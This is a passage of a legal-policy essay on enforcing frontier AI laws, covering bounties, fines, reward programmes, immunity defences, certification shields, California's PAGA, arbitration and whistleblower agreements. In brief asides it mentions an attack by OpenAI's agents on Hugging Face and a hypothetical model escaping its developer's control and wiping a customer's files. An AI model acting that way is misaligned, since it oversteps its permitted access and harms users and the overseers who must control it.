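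A hunter would find it hard to frame an AI developer, because the developer has its own records and expensive lawyers. Hunters are more likely to bring doubtful cases about ambiguous promises, like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and hope the developer settles to avoid handing over internal documents. Becker and Stigler's rule that losers pay would discourage these cases but also many good ones, since few engineers could risk paying a large developer's legal bill.

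Hunters may also wait, and Hanson concedes that someone who sees a crime coming might let it happen and then claim the bounty. If hunters could sell warnings to insurers, they could use the same meetings to negotiate bribes over past crimes, so he would leave prevention to the insurers. He also suggests raising the bounty over time to attract hunters to difficult cases, but this would give a hunter who already had the evidence another reason to wait. Competition limits the problem because a colleague might file first. A frontier AI law could also fine the developer for every day of a violation but base the bounty on only the first week.

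### Fines too large to pay

Hanson's formula produces impossibly large fines when the harm is human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would do $82 billion of expected harm, even without counting future generations. At a 1% chance, the expected harm would be $820 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. The formula also divides the harm by the chance of detection, which would make the fine even larger.

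The essay proposes dropping the formula and aiming only to deter. It argues that talented young researchers have many other career options, and that few would choose one that exposed them to a $1 million fine. Bounty hunters could claim again if the work continued, in the extreme case daily for each person. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would owe $30 billion after a month.

This could discourage an individual from joining a secret project. It is less useful against an established developer that breaks a frontier AI rule, because its staff may not know about the breach, and a court might find daily fines of $1 million on an ordinary engineer wholly disproportionate. For a missing assessment, a fine linked to the developer's revenue would be easier to justify and collect. The fine would only need to exceed what the developer gains by skipping the assessment, adjusted for the chance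 of getting caught, though it would not cover the harm from a disaster.

### Biometric privacy suits in Illinois

Extinction Bounties suggests that the greatest danger may be to lawful research. If the fines are huge and the offence is vague, researchers may avoid anything close to illegal, including work on AI safety. Hanson sees equal enforcement of every law, even against trivial breaches, as an advantage. That is reasonable only if legislators define each offence to cover exactly what they want to punish.

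Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to obtain written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. People whose data is taken without consent can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. They are suing over their own data, so these are not bounty suits, but the fixed sums give lawyers a similar incentive because plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss.

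Few people sued in the early years. In 2019 the ruling in *Rosenbach*, a case about a thumbprint, let people sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. The number of class actions eventually passed a thousand, many of them against employers whose staff scanned their fingers to clock in.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law anew with every scan. The hamburger chain had scanned the fingers of up to 9,500 employees and estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per employee. The court noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law. In August 2024, the state amended it so that each person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. Under that rule, White Castle, which settled for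 about $9.4 million, would have owed $9.5 million if it had been negligent towards all 9,500 employees.

The law also had, on a small scale, the chilling effect that critics fear. Sony kept its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, out of Illinois, although it could have sold the dog there lawfully by asking buyers for consent.

The private suits also achieved what public authorities had not. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over its use of face recognition on users' photographs. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from pictures on the internet, settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and others by agreeing to stop selling access to most private companies across the United States. In Texas, by contrast, only the attorney general can enforce the state's biometric law, and none sued under it until 2022, more than a decade after it took effect. That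 suit, also over face recognition on Facebook, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, more than twice what the company paid in Illinois.

The worst excess in Illinois came from how courts counted violations, and the legislature could correct it without abolishing private suits. The American frontier AI laws don't define what counts as one violation either. If legislators added bounties to these laws as they stand, lawyers would have a strong incentive to count each user or each day separately. One award per unassessed model, as in the bounty clause outlined earlier, would avoid that.

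### The SEC's reward programme

An agency that pays for information can get much of the benefit of a bounty with fewer of these problems, because officials can ignore weak or trivial complaints.

Since 2010, the SEC has had to pay people 10 to 30% of what it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the year to September 2025. The National Law Review reported awards of more than $255 million to 47 people the year before. The totals depend heavily on a few large awards, such as one of about $98 million in 2024.

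The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. This suggests that rewards do attract useless complaints, but dismissing a tip is far cheaper for everyone than fighting a lawsuit. The agency also barred five people for frivolous claims. To discourage waiting, it reduced eight awards because the informant had delayed unreasonably. It reduced four more because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A Hanson-style bounty could include similar deductions.

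An engineer could already use the programme if a developer misled investors about its safety tests. But she would have to show a breach of securities law, and a developer can skip an assessment without telling investors anything false.

### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

A bill in Congress would apply the SEC's approach to the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department enforces American export controls that restrict sales of these chips to China. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, in the amended text published by congress.wiki (2026), would let the department pay informants 10 to 30% of any fine it collected because of their information.

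Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer and would not have to be American. To qualify for a reward, they would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury. Employers could not punish them for reporting, and a worker who was punished could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation.

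The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds. The wtfvote.us page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* listed the Senate bill as "Held at the desk", meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a separate version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us. No later action on either version has come to light, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put three other chip bills into its annual defence bill, but the article did not mention this one.

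People who know about chip smuggling may already have other ways to earn a reward. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* points to a Justice Department pilot programme that covers some export violations.

### A reward clause for frontier AI rules

No known AI safety bill offers a comparable reward. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not pay informants. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers or violations involving AI but would not give them a share of any penalty.

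The SEC's formula would not work in SB 53 because the penalty for one violation can never exceed the SEC's $1 million threshold. Even without the threshold, a percentage of that penalty would be as weak an incentive as a relator's share. The state could instead pay a flat reward of, say, $2 million from a public fund, regardless of the size of the penalty, whenever information led officials to confirm that a developer had violated its framework.

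Legislators should also be careful about whom they exclude from rewards. The chip bill generally denies rewards to people who learned of a violation through certain compliance or internal audit roles, unless they reported it inside the company and waited 120 days. The rule gives a company time to correct its mistakes, but a similar one for AI might exclude some of the people who check whether assessments took place. Four months is a long time to leave an unassessed model in use. A frontier AI law could shorten the wait to a few days after release, or waive it when the danger is serious.

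The chip bill allows rewards for information from a person's own analysis. Under a similar clause, outside watchdogs such as Midas Project staff could also seek rewards for comparing a developer's framework with its release documents. If California had adopted the chip bill's deadlines, the attorney general would have had 60 days to decide whether the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was credible.

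## Immunity of officials, contractors and private enforcers

Qualified immunity does not protect an AI company in an ordinary suit over a frontier AI rule. The defence spares people who carry out government work from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established federal right. A nonprofit that sues over a missing assessment is suing a private company, usually under state law and for a court order instead of damages. Any one of those facts would normally rule the defence out.

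The Supreme Court's *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) shows how the defence works. Nicholas Delia, a firefighter in Rialto, California, was on sick leave when private investigators saw him buying insulation. The city suspected he was working on his house, and during an internal inquiry officials ordered him to produce the insulation for inspection. An appeals court held that the order violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, but that the officials were not liable to him because the law had not been clear at the time.

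Immunity can affect enforcement of AI rules when a developer sues the person enforcing a rule, when a developer works for the government, or when a citizen sues officials.

### When a developer sues a bounty hunter

Suppose a state's bounty law requires a court clerk to freeze $100 million of a developer's money as soon as a bounty hunter files a complaint. The developer could sue the hunter under Section 1983, an 1871 federal statute that allows suits against people who violate federal rights under the authority of state law. It would claim that the hunter took its property without due process. Most constitutional rights restrict only governments, so the developer would have to show state action, meaning that the hunter's conduct is attributable to the state.

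The test for treating private conduct as state action comes from the Supreme Court's *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982). A Virginia oil supplier claimed that a truck-stop operator owed it money and might dispose of his property. A clerk issued a writ on the supplier's word alone, and a sheriff attached the property. The Court asked whether the harm came from a right or rule that the state had created, and whether the supplier could fairly be called a state actor. A private person can qualify as a state actor by acting with officials or getting significant help from them. The supplier met both conditions because Virginia had created the procedure and the sheriff had carried it out.

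A bounty hunter who only files a complaint and waits for a ruling is probably not a state actor. The Court limited its decision to seizures before judgment, and denied that merely using a state's legal procedures makes someone a state actor. The developer could reply that the oil supplier was collecting its own debt, whereas a bounty hunter enforces a public rule, which is normally the government's job. That argument is strongest under a law like SB 8, which only private people can enforce. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, identified state action as the key question in any federal suit against an SB 8 plaintiff. *Abortion groups can't sue private Texans who thought about suing*, in the Southeast Texas Record, reports that a federal judge dismissed one such suit, against five Texans who had shown an interest in enforcing the law, on standing grounds.

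A private enforcer who counts as a state actor probably won't get qualified immunity. In 1986, Bill Cole fell out with Howard Wyatt, his partner in a cattle business. Mississippi law let Cole have disputed property seized by posting a bond and swearing that he was entitled to it, and judges had no discretion to refuse. The sheriff took 24 cattle and a tractor. A federal judge later held the law unconstitutional but gave the sheriff and his deputies qualified immunity. In *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Cole and his lawyer could not claim that immunity. It exists so that the threat of damages does not make officials timid or deter good candidates from public service, and those reasons did not apply to Cole, who held no office and was pursuing his own interests.

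The Court treats people hired by the government differently, though not always. Rialto had hired Steve Filarsky, a private lawyer with 29 years' experience, to question Delia. The appeals court gave qualified immunity to the officials who worked with Filarsky but not to him. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It noted that private citizens did much of the government's work in the nineteenth century, when Abraham Lincoln sometimes served as a prosecutor while in private practice. It also reasoned that experts might refuse public work if they could be sued and the officials working with them could not.

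In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court voted five to four to deny qualified immunity to guards employed by a company that ran a prison for Tennessee. A prisoner had accused them of injuring him with extremely tight restraints. The company ran the prison for profit and with little direct state supervision. It had to carry insurance and could lose its contract if its guards were too aggressive or too timid, so the Court saw less need for immunity to keep them from being timid.

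A bounty hunter is much closer to Cole than to Filarsky, because the state has not hired the hunter, who chooses the target and keeps some or all of the money. A professional bounty firm would also resemble the prison company, because it could buy insurance and treat lawsuits as a business cost. But an engineer whom the attorney general hires to check whether a developer followed its framework could probably claim the same immunity as Filarsky. A state that replaces its attorney general with bounty hunters therefore removes a protection from the people enforcing its rule. It cannot restore that protection in the bounty law, because states cannot grant immunity from Section 1983.

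The hunter would still have other defences. In *Wyatt*, the Supreme Court left open whether private defendants could argue that they had relied on the law in good faith, and several appeals courts have since accepted that argument. Those courts used it to protect unions that had collected fees from non-members before the Supreme Court held such fees unconstitutional in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). A hunter who used a bounty law before any court had questioned it could make the same argument. The First Amendment right to petition the courts also generally protects people from liability for bringing a lawsuit, unless the suit is baseless and meant to harass. Legislators could avoid most of the remaining risk by not letting hunters freeze or seize anything before judgment.

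### Developers that work for the government

A developer with a government contract may argue that it only followed the government's instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company building dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

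GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, claimed that this defence gave it a right not to face trial. Alejandro Menocal, who was held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and could do other work for $1 a day. GEO argued that its federal contract had required these policies. The trial judge found that it had not, and GEO appealed at once.

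On 25 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that the company could not appeal until the trial court had finished with the case. Justice Elena Kagan explained that an immunity can protect someone who broke the law, whereas *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. She added that the government's own immunity does not pass to its contractors. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Samuel Alito thought her distinction too simple because qualified immunity also often depends on whether an official broke the law.

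The ruling makes it harder for a contractor to delay a case. An official who is denied qualified immunity can often appeal before trial. GEO's appeal took more than three years. An AI developer relying on *Yearsley* will now have to respond to any demands for its internal documents and go through trial before it can appeal the denial of that defense.

Suppose a federal agency buys the model in the running example. If the contract does not mention the loss-of-control assessment, skipping it was the developer's own choice, much as GEO chose its own work rules, and *Yearsley* gives the developer no defence. If the agency ordered immediate delivery without the assessment, the developer has a better argument. But a judge would have to decide whether the agency could lawfully excuse the developer from a state's frontier AI law. The order also would not cover releasing the same model to the public.

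A separate defence covers products built to the government's design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine Corps helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

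- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Frontier models fit these conditions badly. Developers train a model and then test how it behaves, so the government is unlikely to have specified the behaviour that caused the harm. An agency that buys a model already on sale to the public did not design it. *Boyle* would be more useful to a developer if the Pentagon had ordered a version without a particular safeguard after hearing about the risks. Even then, the defence concerns claims for harm from a defective design, so it would do little against a nonprofit suing to make the developer produce a missing assessment.

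### Suits against officials who use AI

People harmed by a government's use of AI can seek damages, a court order to stop it, or both. Qualified immunity makes damages harder to win from officials unless they violated a clearly established right, but it does not prevent a court from ordering them to stop. Courts usually look for an earlier ruling on similar facts before they call a right clearly established, and there are few such rulings on AI. The right must also be federal, so breaking a state's AI rule does not by itself make an official liable under Section 1983.

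Governments have sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue them without their consent. Congress has consented to many suits for court orders against federal agencies. It has also consented to some negligence claims, but not to those over policy choices. The states' immunity generally keeps damages claims against them out of federal court. Under *Ex parte Young*, a federal court can still order a state official to obey federal law, but *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1984) prevents it from ordering that official to obey state law.

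That matters because many rules on how officials use AI are state rules. For example, Connecticut's 2026 AI bill, SB 5, as amended by the Senate, required state agencies to assess an AI system's impact when they acquired it and barred them from using AI for certain functions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Suppose an agency skips the assessment and buys a system that wrongly refuses someone benefits. A federal court could not order the agency to do the assessment, but it could order a fair hearing if the refusal had violated the applicant's right to due process. To enforce the assessment rule, the applicant would have to go to state court and fit within one of the state's exceptions to its immunity, such as the one for officials who exceed their legal powers.

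Cities are easier to sue because they have neither sovereign nor qualified immunity, but a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a face-recognition match alone. Damages against one officer might not have changed how the police used the software.

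### Making officials enforce a rule

A nonprofit might ask a court to order the attorney general to act on its complaint, but courts rarely issue such orders. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a Texas mother wanted prosecutors to charge her child's father with failing to pay support. They refused because state courts had read the law to cover only the children of married parents. The Supreme Court held that she lacked standing because a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. It also reasoned that a prosecution might put the father in jail without producing any money for the child.

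Another obstacle is that officials have to choose among cases. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners argued that the drugs used in lethal injections had not been approved for that purpose, and asked the Food and Drug Administration to intervene. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. An agency has to weigh its chances of winning a case against other uses of its staff, and it usually knows more about these things than a judge. The presumption does not apply if the statute tells the agency when it must act.

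Even mandatory wording may not be enough to let others sue when officials fail to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued, claiming that the federal government was not arresting all the immigrants whom Congress had said it "shall" arrest. The states could show that this cost them money, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, relying heavily on *Linda R.S.* It suggested that the result might differ if the government entirely abandoned its duty to enforce a law, or if Congress had expressly authorised such suits.

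A nonprofit would face all these problems if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the US attorney general ignored a developer's missing assessment. Its challenge would have the best chance of succeeding if the attorney general had announced that the government would never enforce the act. A quiet decision to pursue other cases would be almost impossible to challenge.

These are federal rulings, but California reaches a similar result under different rules. Its courts can order officials to perform a non-discretionary duty, and sometimes let citizens without a personal injury ask for such an order. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way to report critical safety incidents, so a resident could probably sue if the office never did. But seeking a penalty from OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex is discretionary, so a court would leave that decision to the attorney general.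 A private right to sue the developer avoids this problem because the judge has to decide only whether the developer broke the rule.

### Liability shields for certified developers

Legislators can also protect developers from some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims, such as negligence, over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, and the government would try to stop them from lowering their standards to do so.

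Ball's shield differs in purpose and origin from qualified immunity, which judges developed so that people could do government work without fearing damages every time the law was unclear. The shield is a bargain in which a private company accepts oversight in exchange for protection from ordinary lawsuits. Someone harmed by a hacker who misused a certified model would have no tort claim against the developer, though the certification might have made the attack less likely.

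A shield limited to misuse would not block every private suit. It would not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, because no customer had misused the agents. Ball would also leave consumer-protection law in place, so a nonprofit could probably still use California's Unfair Competition Law to seek a missing assessment.

California's SB 813 would have given a similar shield to developers that met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed this session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

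Connecticut passed a much weaker law. *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI models follow best practices for preventing harm. The programme replaced a similar pilot in SB 5 (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

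A developer sued for personal injury or property damage may show the court that one of these organisations had verified its model. The law does not require the court to find in the developer's favour, or even to presume that the developer took enough care. The verification must also cover the kind of harm at issue. If a model escaped its developer's control and wiped a customer's files, for example, the developer could not use a verification that had checked only whether the model helped people make weapons.

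The certificate is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement case. It also would not help a developer against a nonprofit seeking only a court order, because such a suit is not a claim for injury or damage. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the organisation about something important or failed to make a correction that the organisation required. Read literally, these three exceptions suspend the whole rule on evidence, including the part that keeps certificates out of the state's own cases. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reads them more sensibly, as making the certificate inadmissible.

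| Protection | Who can use it | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified immunity | Officials and some people the government hires | Blocks damages, often before trial | The person violated a clearly established federal right |
| *Yearsley* defence | Government contractors | Defeats liability for work the government authorised | The contractor exceeded its instructions, or they were unlawful |
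| *Boyle* defence | Makers of products built to government specifications | Defeats state-law claims over the design | The specifications were vague, the product departed from them or the maker hid a danger |
| Ball's proposed shield | Developers that choose certification | Blocks tort claims over customers' misuse | The claim concerns something else, such as consumer protection |
| Connecticut's certificate | Developers of verified models | Gives the court evidence in the developer's favour | The harm is outside its scope, or the developer was reckless or misled the verifier |

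AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives the organisations a reason to be lenient. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. Connecticut's law requires each organisation to have a policy on conflicts of interest. The state can suspend or withdraw its approval of an organisation that is not independent or whose checks are ineffective or misleading, even if nobody has been hurt. Connecticut's certificate also gives developers only weak legal protection, which limits how much a lenient organisation can help them. Under a full shield like the one in SB 813, an injured person could lose the whole claim because of a careless certification.

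## California's Private Attorneys General Act and contracts that waive suits for the state

A developer can also use contracts to keep its own staff from suing. When an engineer is hired, she may accept an arbitration clause, which sends any dispute with the company to a private arbitrator. When she leaves, she may sign a release giving up her claims in return for severance pay. She can bargain over her own claims, but it is less clear whether she can sign away the power to bring a claim that belongs to the state, such as one seeking a penalty for breaking a frontier AI rule. California's courts have argued over that question for more than a decade under a labour statute, the Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA).

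### Workers who sue for the state's penalties

PAGA lets workers sue their employer for civil penalties that otherwise only the state could collect. The legislature passed it because the state's labour agencies lacked the staff to enforce the law alone. A PAGA suit resembles a qui tam suit, except that the worker must have suffered a violation and shares part of the penalty with colleagues.

Suppose a warehouse denies its staff the meal breaks the law requires. A worker first sends a notice to the state and the employer, setting out the facts and the Labor Code sections the employer broke. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons in Support of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) explains that this gives the state the first chance to prosecute. Officials have 65 days to announce an investigation and then 120 days to carry it out. If they do nothing,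 the worker can sue. The agency receives 65% of any penalty and the affected workers share 35%. A judge must approve any settlement.

Before 2024, a worker who had suffered one violation could also sue over different kinds of violations against colleagues. A 2024 reform generally limited workers to suing over the kinds they had personally suffered in the year before the notice. Workers whose lawyers belong to a qualifying nonprofit legal aid group can still sue over other kinds. The reform also raised the workers' share from 25% and let employers correct more violations before a case proceeds. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before the notice arrived can owe as little as 15% of the full penalty, and one that takes those steps within 60 days after the notice can owe 30%, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With PAGA*.

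The number of PAGA notices has kept rising. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #10*, which draws on state data, counts 9,464 in 2024 and about 9,981 in 2025, the most in any year. Recoveries are harder to measure. California Employment Law Report's *Five Numbers That Tell the Story of California PAGA and Class Actions* (2026) reports $1.3 billion in settlements in the first half of 2026, but that total includes class actions. Before the reform, PAGA brought the state nearly $200 million a year, according to CalMatters (2024). The state then took 75% of penalties, so employers paid less than $270 million a year in penalties. Most of the $1.3 billion is therefore probably compensation and lawyers' fees.

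The state agency complains that some lawyers send notices in bulk. In the year to June 2025, five law firms filed about a quarter of all notices. One firm filed 222 but reported only five lawsuits, which the agency sees as a sign that some lawyers use notices mainly to get quick settlements. In November 2026 the agency adopted rules that require a standard form, facts specific to the worker and a signed certification that the claims have a basis. The rules still needed approval from another state office when Legal 500's *What The California LWDA’s Modified PAGA Regulations Mean For Employers* (2026) described them.

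A similar law for frontier AI would attract fewer template notices, because there are only a handful of developers and each notice would have to name a broken promise. But it would not ensure that the state spent its share of the penalties on enforcement. PAGA penalties go into a fund for labour enforcement and education, yet in the *California State Budget — 2025-26* the state lent $400 million that it did not expect the fund to need to the general budget.

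### Arbitration clauses and the state's claim

An arbitration clause does not bind a public agency that never signed it. Waffle House dismissed Eric Baker, who had agreed to arbitrate any dispute about his job, after he had a seizure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, sued the company for disability discrimination and sought back pay and reinstatement for him. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let the agency's suit proceed in court even though Baker himself would have had to arbitrate. Similarly, a clause in an engineer's employment contract could not stop California's attorney general from suing the employer.

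Waivers are a harder problem under PAGA because the employee who sues for the state has usually signed one. Arshavir Iskanian, a driver, had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer and to bring no class or representative suit. In *Iskanian v. CLS Transportation* (2014), the California Supreme Court enforced his waiver of class actions but not his waiver of PAGA suits. Under California law, a private agreement cannot override a statute meant to benefit the public. If employers could require every new hire to waive PAGA suits, they could largely avoid its penalties.

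The court then addressed the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and overrides state rules that conflict with it. It reasoned that the federal act concerns private disputes, whereas a PAGA suit is a dispute between the employer and the state. It wrote that the suit's "sole purpose" is to serve the state's interest in enforcing the Labor Code. Workers could still choose not to sue once they knew of a violation, but an employer could not make them waive the right to sue in advance. Duane Morris reports that PAGA notices rose from 1,606 in 2013 to 4,530 in 2014 and links the increase to the change in arbitration law.

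The US Supreme Court partly overrode *Iskanian* in *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022). Angie Moriana, a former sales representative, had sued over her own late final pay and many violations against her colleagues. The Court divided her suit into an individual claim for penalties over violations against her and a non-individual claim for penalties over violations against others. California had to honour her agreement to arbitrate the individual claim. The Court rejected the idea that a claim is exempt from the federal act simply because it belongs to a state. But it left in place California's ban on contracts that waive PAGA suits altogether.

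The Court also thought that Moriana would lose standing under PAGA to pursue the claim about her colleagues once her own had gone to arbitration. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading of state law in *Adolph v. Uber* (2023). Erik Adolph, who delivered food for Uber, claimed that the company had wrongly treated him as a contractor. The court held that a worker has standing if the employer committed at least one violation against that worker, even if the worker's own claim goes to arbitration. A judge can pause the rest of the case until the arbitrator decides. If the arbitrator finds no violation against the worker, the worker also loses standing to pursue claims about colleagues. Mondaq's *California Employment Law Notes* reports that Alexander Sorokunov could not continue his PAGA suit for this reason after he lost an arbitration against the technology company NetApp.

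Some workers now avoid arbitration by suing only over violations against other workers, which lawyers call a "headless" PAGA action. If an employer owes penalties of $100 for each of 500 workers in each of 26 pay periods, the total is $1.3 million. A worker who leaves out the $2,600 for violations against herself can still sue for $1,297,400.

California's appeals courts disagree about whether a worker can bring a PAGA suit only on behalf of colleagues. PAGA authorises a suit "on behalf of the employee and other current or former employees." In *Leeper v. Shipt* (2024), one court held that every PAGA suit therefore includes an individual claim, which the employer can send to arbitration even if the worker never mentions it. In *Castillo v. Belkorp* (2026), another court let a former technician sue only for his colleagues. It read the "and" in that phrase as "and/or," according to Seyfarth's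 *PAGA Paraphrased* (2026). It also held that the 2024 reform changed who may sue but not which penalties they must seek.

The California Supreme Court heard *Leeper* on 3 November 2026. Kutner (2026), in *Calif. Justices Unsure If 'Headless' PAGA Claims Are OK*, reported no clear sign of which way the justices were leaning. Their ruling is due by 1 February 2027, according to National Law Review's *Employee May Pursue “Headless” PAGA Action That Cannot Be Compelled To Arbitration*. If employers win, most PAGA suits will start a year and a half or more later, by the estimate of a lawyer on the workers' side, Dixon, in *What’s at Stake for Workers in Leeper v. Shipt?*

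These cases affect how a legislature should write a PAGA-style law for frontier AI. PAGA enforces only the Labor Code, and SB 53's duty to follow a framework is in the Business and Professions Code, so PAGA does not cover a developer that skips an assessment. If California let safety staff sue for SB 53's penalty, an engineer would have no individual claim to split off for arbitration under *Viking River*, because skipping an assessment is not a violation against her in particular. The developer could still argue that her arbitration clause covers the whole dispute, and the state could not simply ban such clauses because the Federal Arbitration Act would override the ban.

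The state could instead make clear that it owns the entire penalty and pays the engineer a reward out of it. A judge would then find it harder to treat the case as the engineer's private dispute. Suits under a law like Texas's HB 7, which assigns the whole claim to the plaintiff, would be easier to force into arbitration.

### Orders that protect the public

California applies a similar principle to customers who sign arbitration clauses and then ask a court to protect other people. Sharon McGill paid for a plan that was supposed to cover her Citibank credit card payments if she lost her job, and she sued over how the bank marketed it. Her contract sent all disputes to arbitration and barred the arbitrator from issuing any order for the benefit of the public. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that left her nowhere to ask for a "public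 injunction," which it defined as an order whose main purpose and effect is to stop unlawful acts that threaten the general public with future harm.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Blair v. Rent-A-Center* (2019) that the Federal Arbitration Act does not override *McGill*. It then narrowed the rule in two 2021 cases. In *Hodges v. Comcast*, a customer sought an order changing how the cable company handled subscribers' data. The court held that the order would benefit only Comcast's subscribers, so it was private relief and the customer had to arbitrate. In *DiCarlo v. MoneyLion*, the court held that the contract satisfied *McGill* because it allowed an arbitrator to issue a public injunction. California's own appeals courts have been more generous to customers, and one declined to follow *Hodges* in *Ramsey v. Comcast* (2023).

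A paying ChatGPT user who sought an order for a missing loss-of-control assessment could probably satisfy even *Hodges*, because a model that escapes its developer endangers people who have never used it. An order about how OpenAI stores its users' conversations would be more like the one in *Hodges*. *DiCarlo* is a bigger obstacle, because a developer can write its terms so that an arbitrator decides whether to issue the order. The Unfair Competition Law also requires the user to have lost money because of the missing assessment. All this assumes that the user validly accepted the terms.

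### Releases signed before a whistleblower sues

A release ends a claim, while an arbitration clause only changes who decides it. If a company could buy a release from the only insider who knew about a fraud, the government might never learn of it. In the earlier false-certification example, the developer owed the government $15 million, and the engineer's reward was at most $3.75 million if the government joined. If the developer paid her $4 million for a release, both would be better off at the public's expense.

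In *United States ex rel. Green v. Northrop* (1995), the Ninth Circuit considered whether a private settlement can waive a suit brought on the government's behalf. Michael Green had settled a dispute over his dismissal from Northrop, a defence contractor, and released all his claims. He then filed a qui tam suit that accused the company of overcharging the government. The court refused to enforce the release because the government had known nothing about his allegations or the settlement. Enforcing it would have weakened the financial incentive for insiders to come forward.

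The same court reached the opposite result in *United States ex rel. Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang Albany* (1997). The federal government had learned of Hall's allegations and investigated them before he signed his release. The public no longer needed his lawsuit to reveal them, so the release was valid. A whistleblower who has already filed is in a stronger position, because settling a qui tam suit requires the written consent of the court and the US attorney general.

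Employers have had less success using arbitration clauses against relators. In *United States ex rel. Welch v. My Left Foot Children's Therapy* (2017), the Ninth Circuit kept a therapist's qui tam suit in court because her agreement covered only her own claims against her employer, and the fraud claim belonged to the government. The ruling depended on the agreement's wording, so an employer with a broader clause could rely on *Viking River*, where the Supreme Court declined to exempt claims owned by governments from the Federal Arbitration Act.

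### Nondisclosure agreements at AI companies

A nondisclosure agreement can prevent a case from starting, because it discourages staff from revealing the evidence. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people anyway.

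Several laws limit these agreements. California's general whistleblower statute bars employers from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting violations to the government. Federal law gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from making the reports it protects. It covers reports to officials or responsible colleagues, but not to journalists or watchdogs, so it would not protect an engineer who sent confidential test results to the Midas Project.

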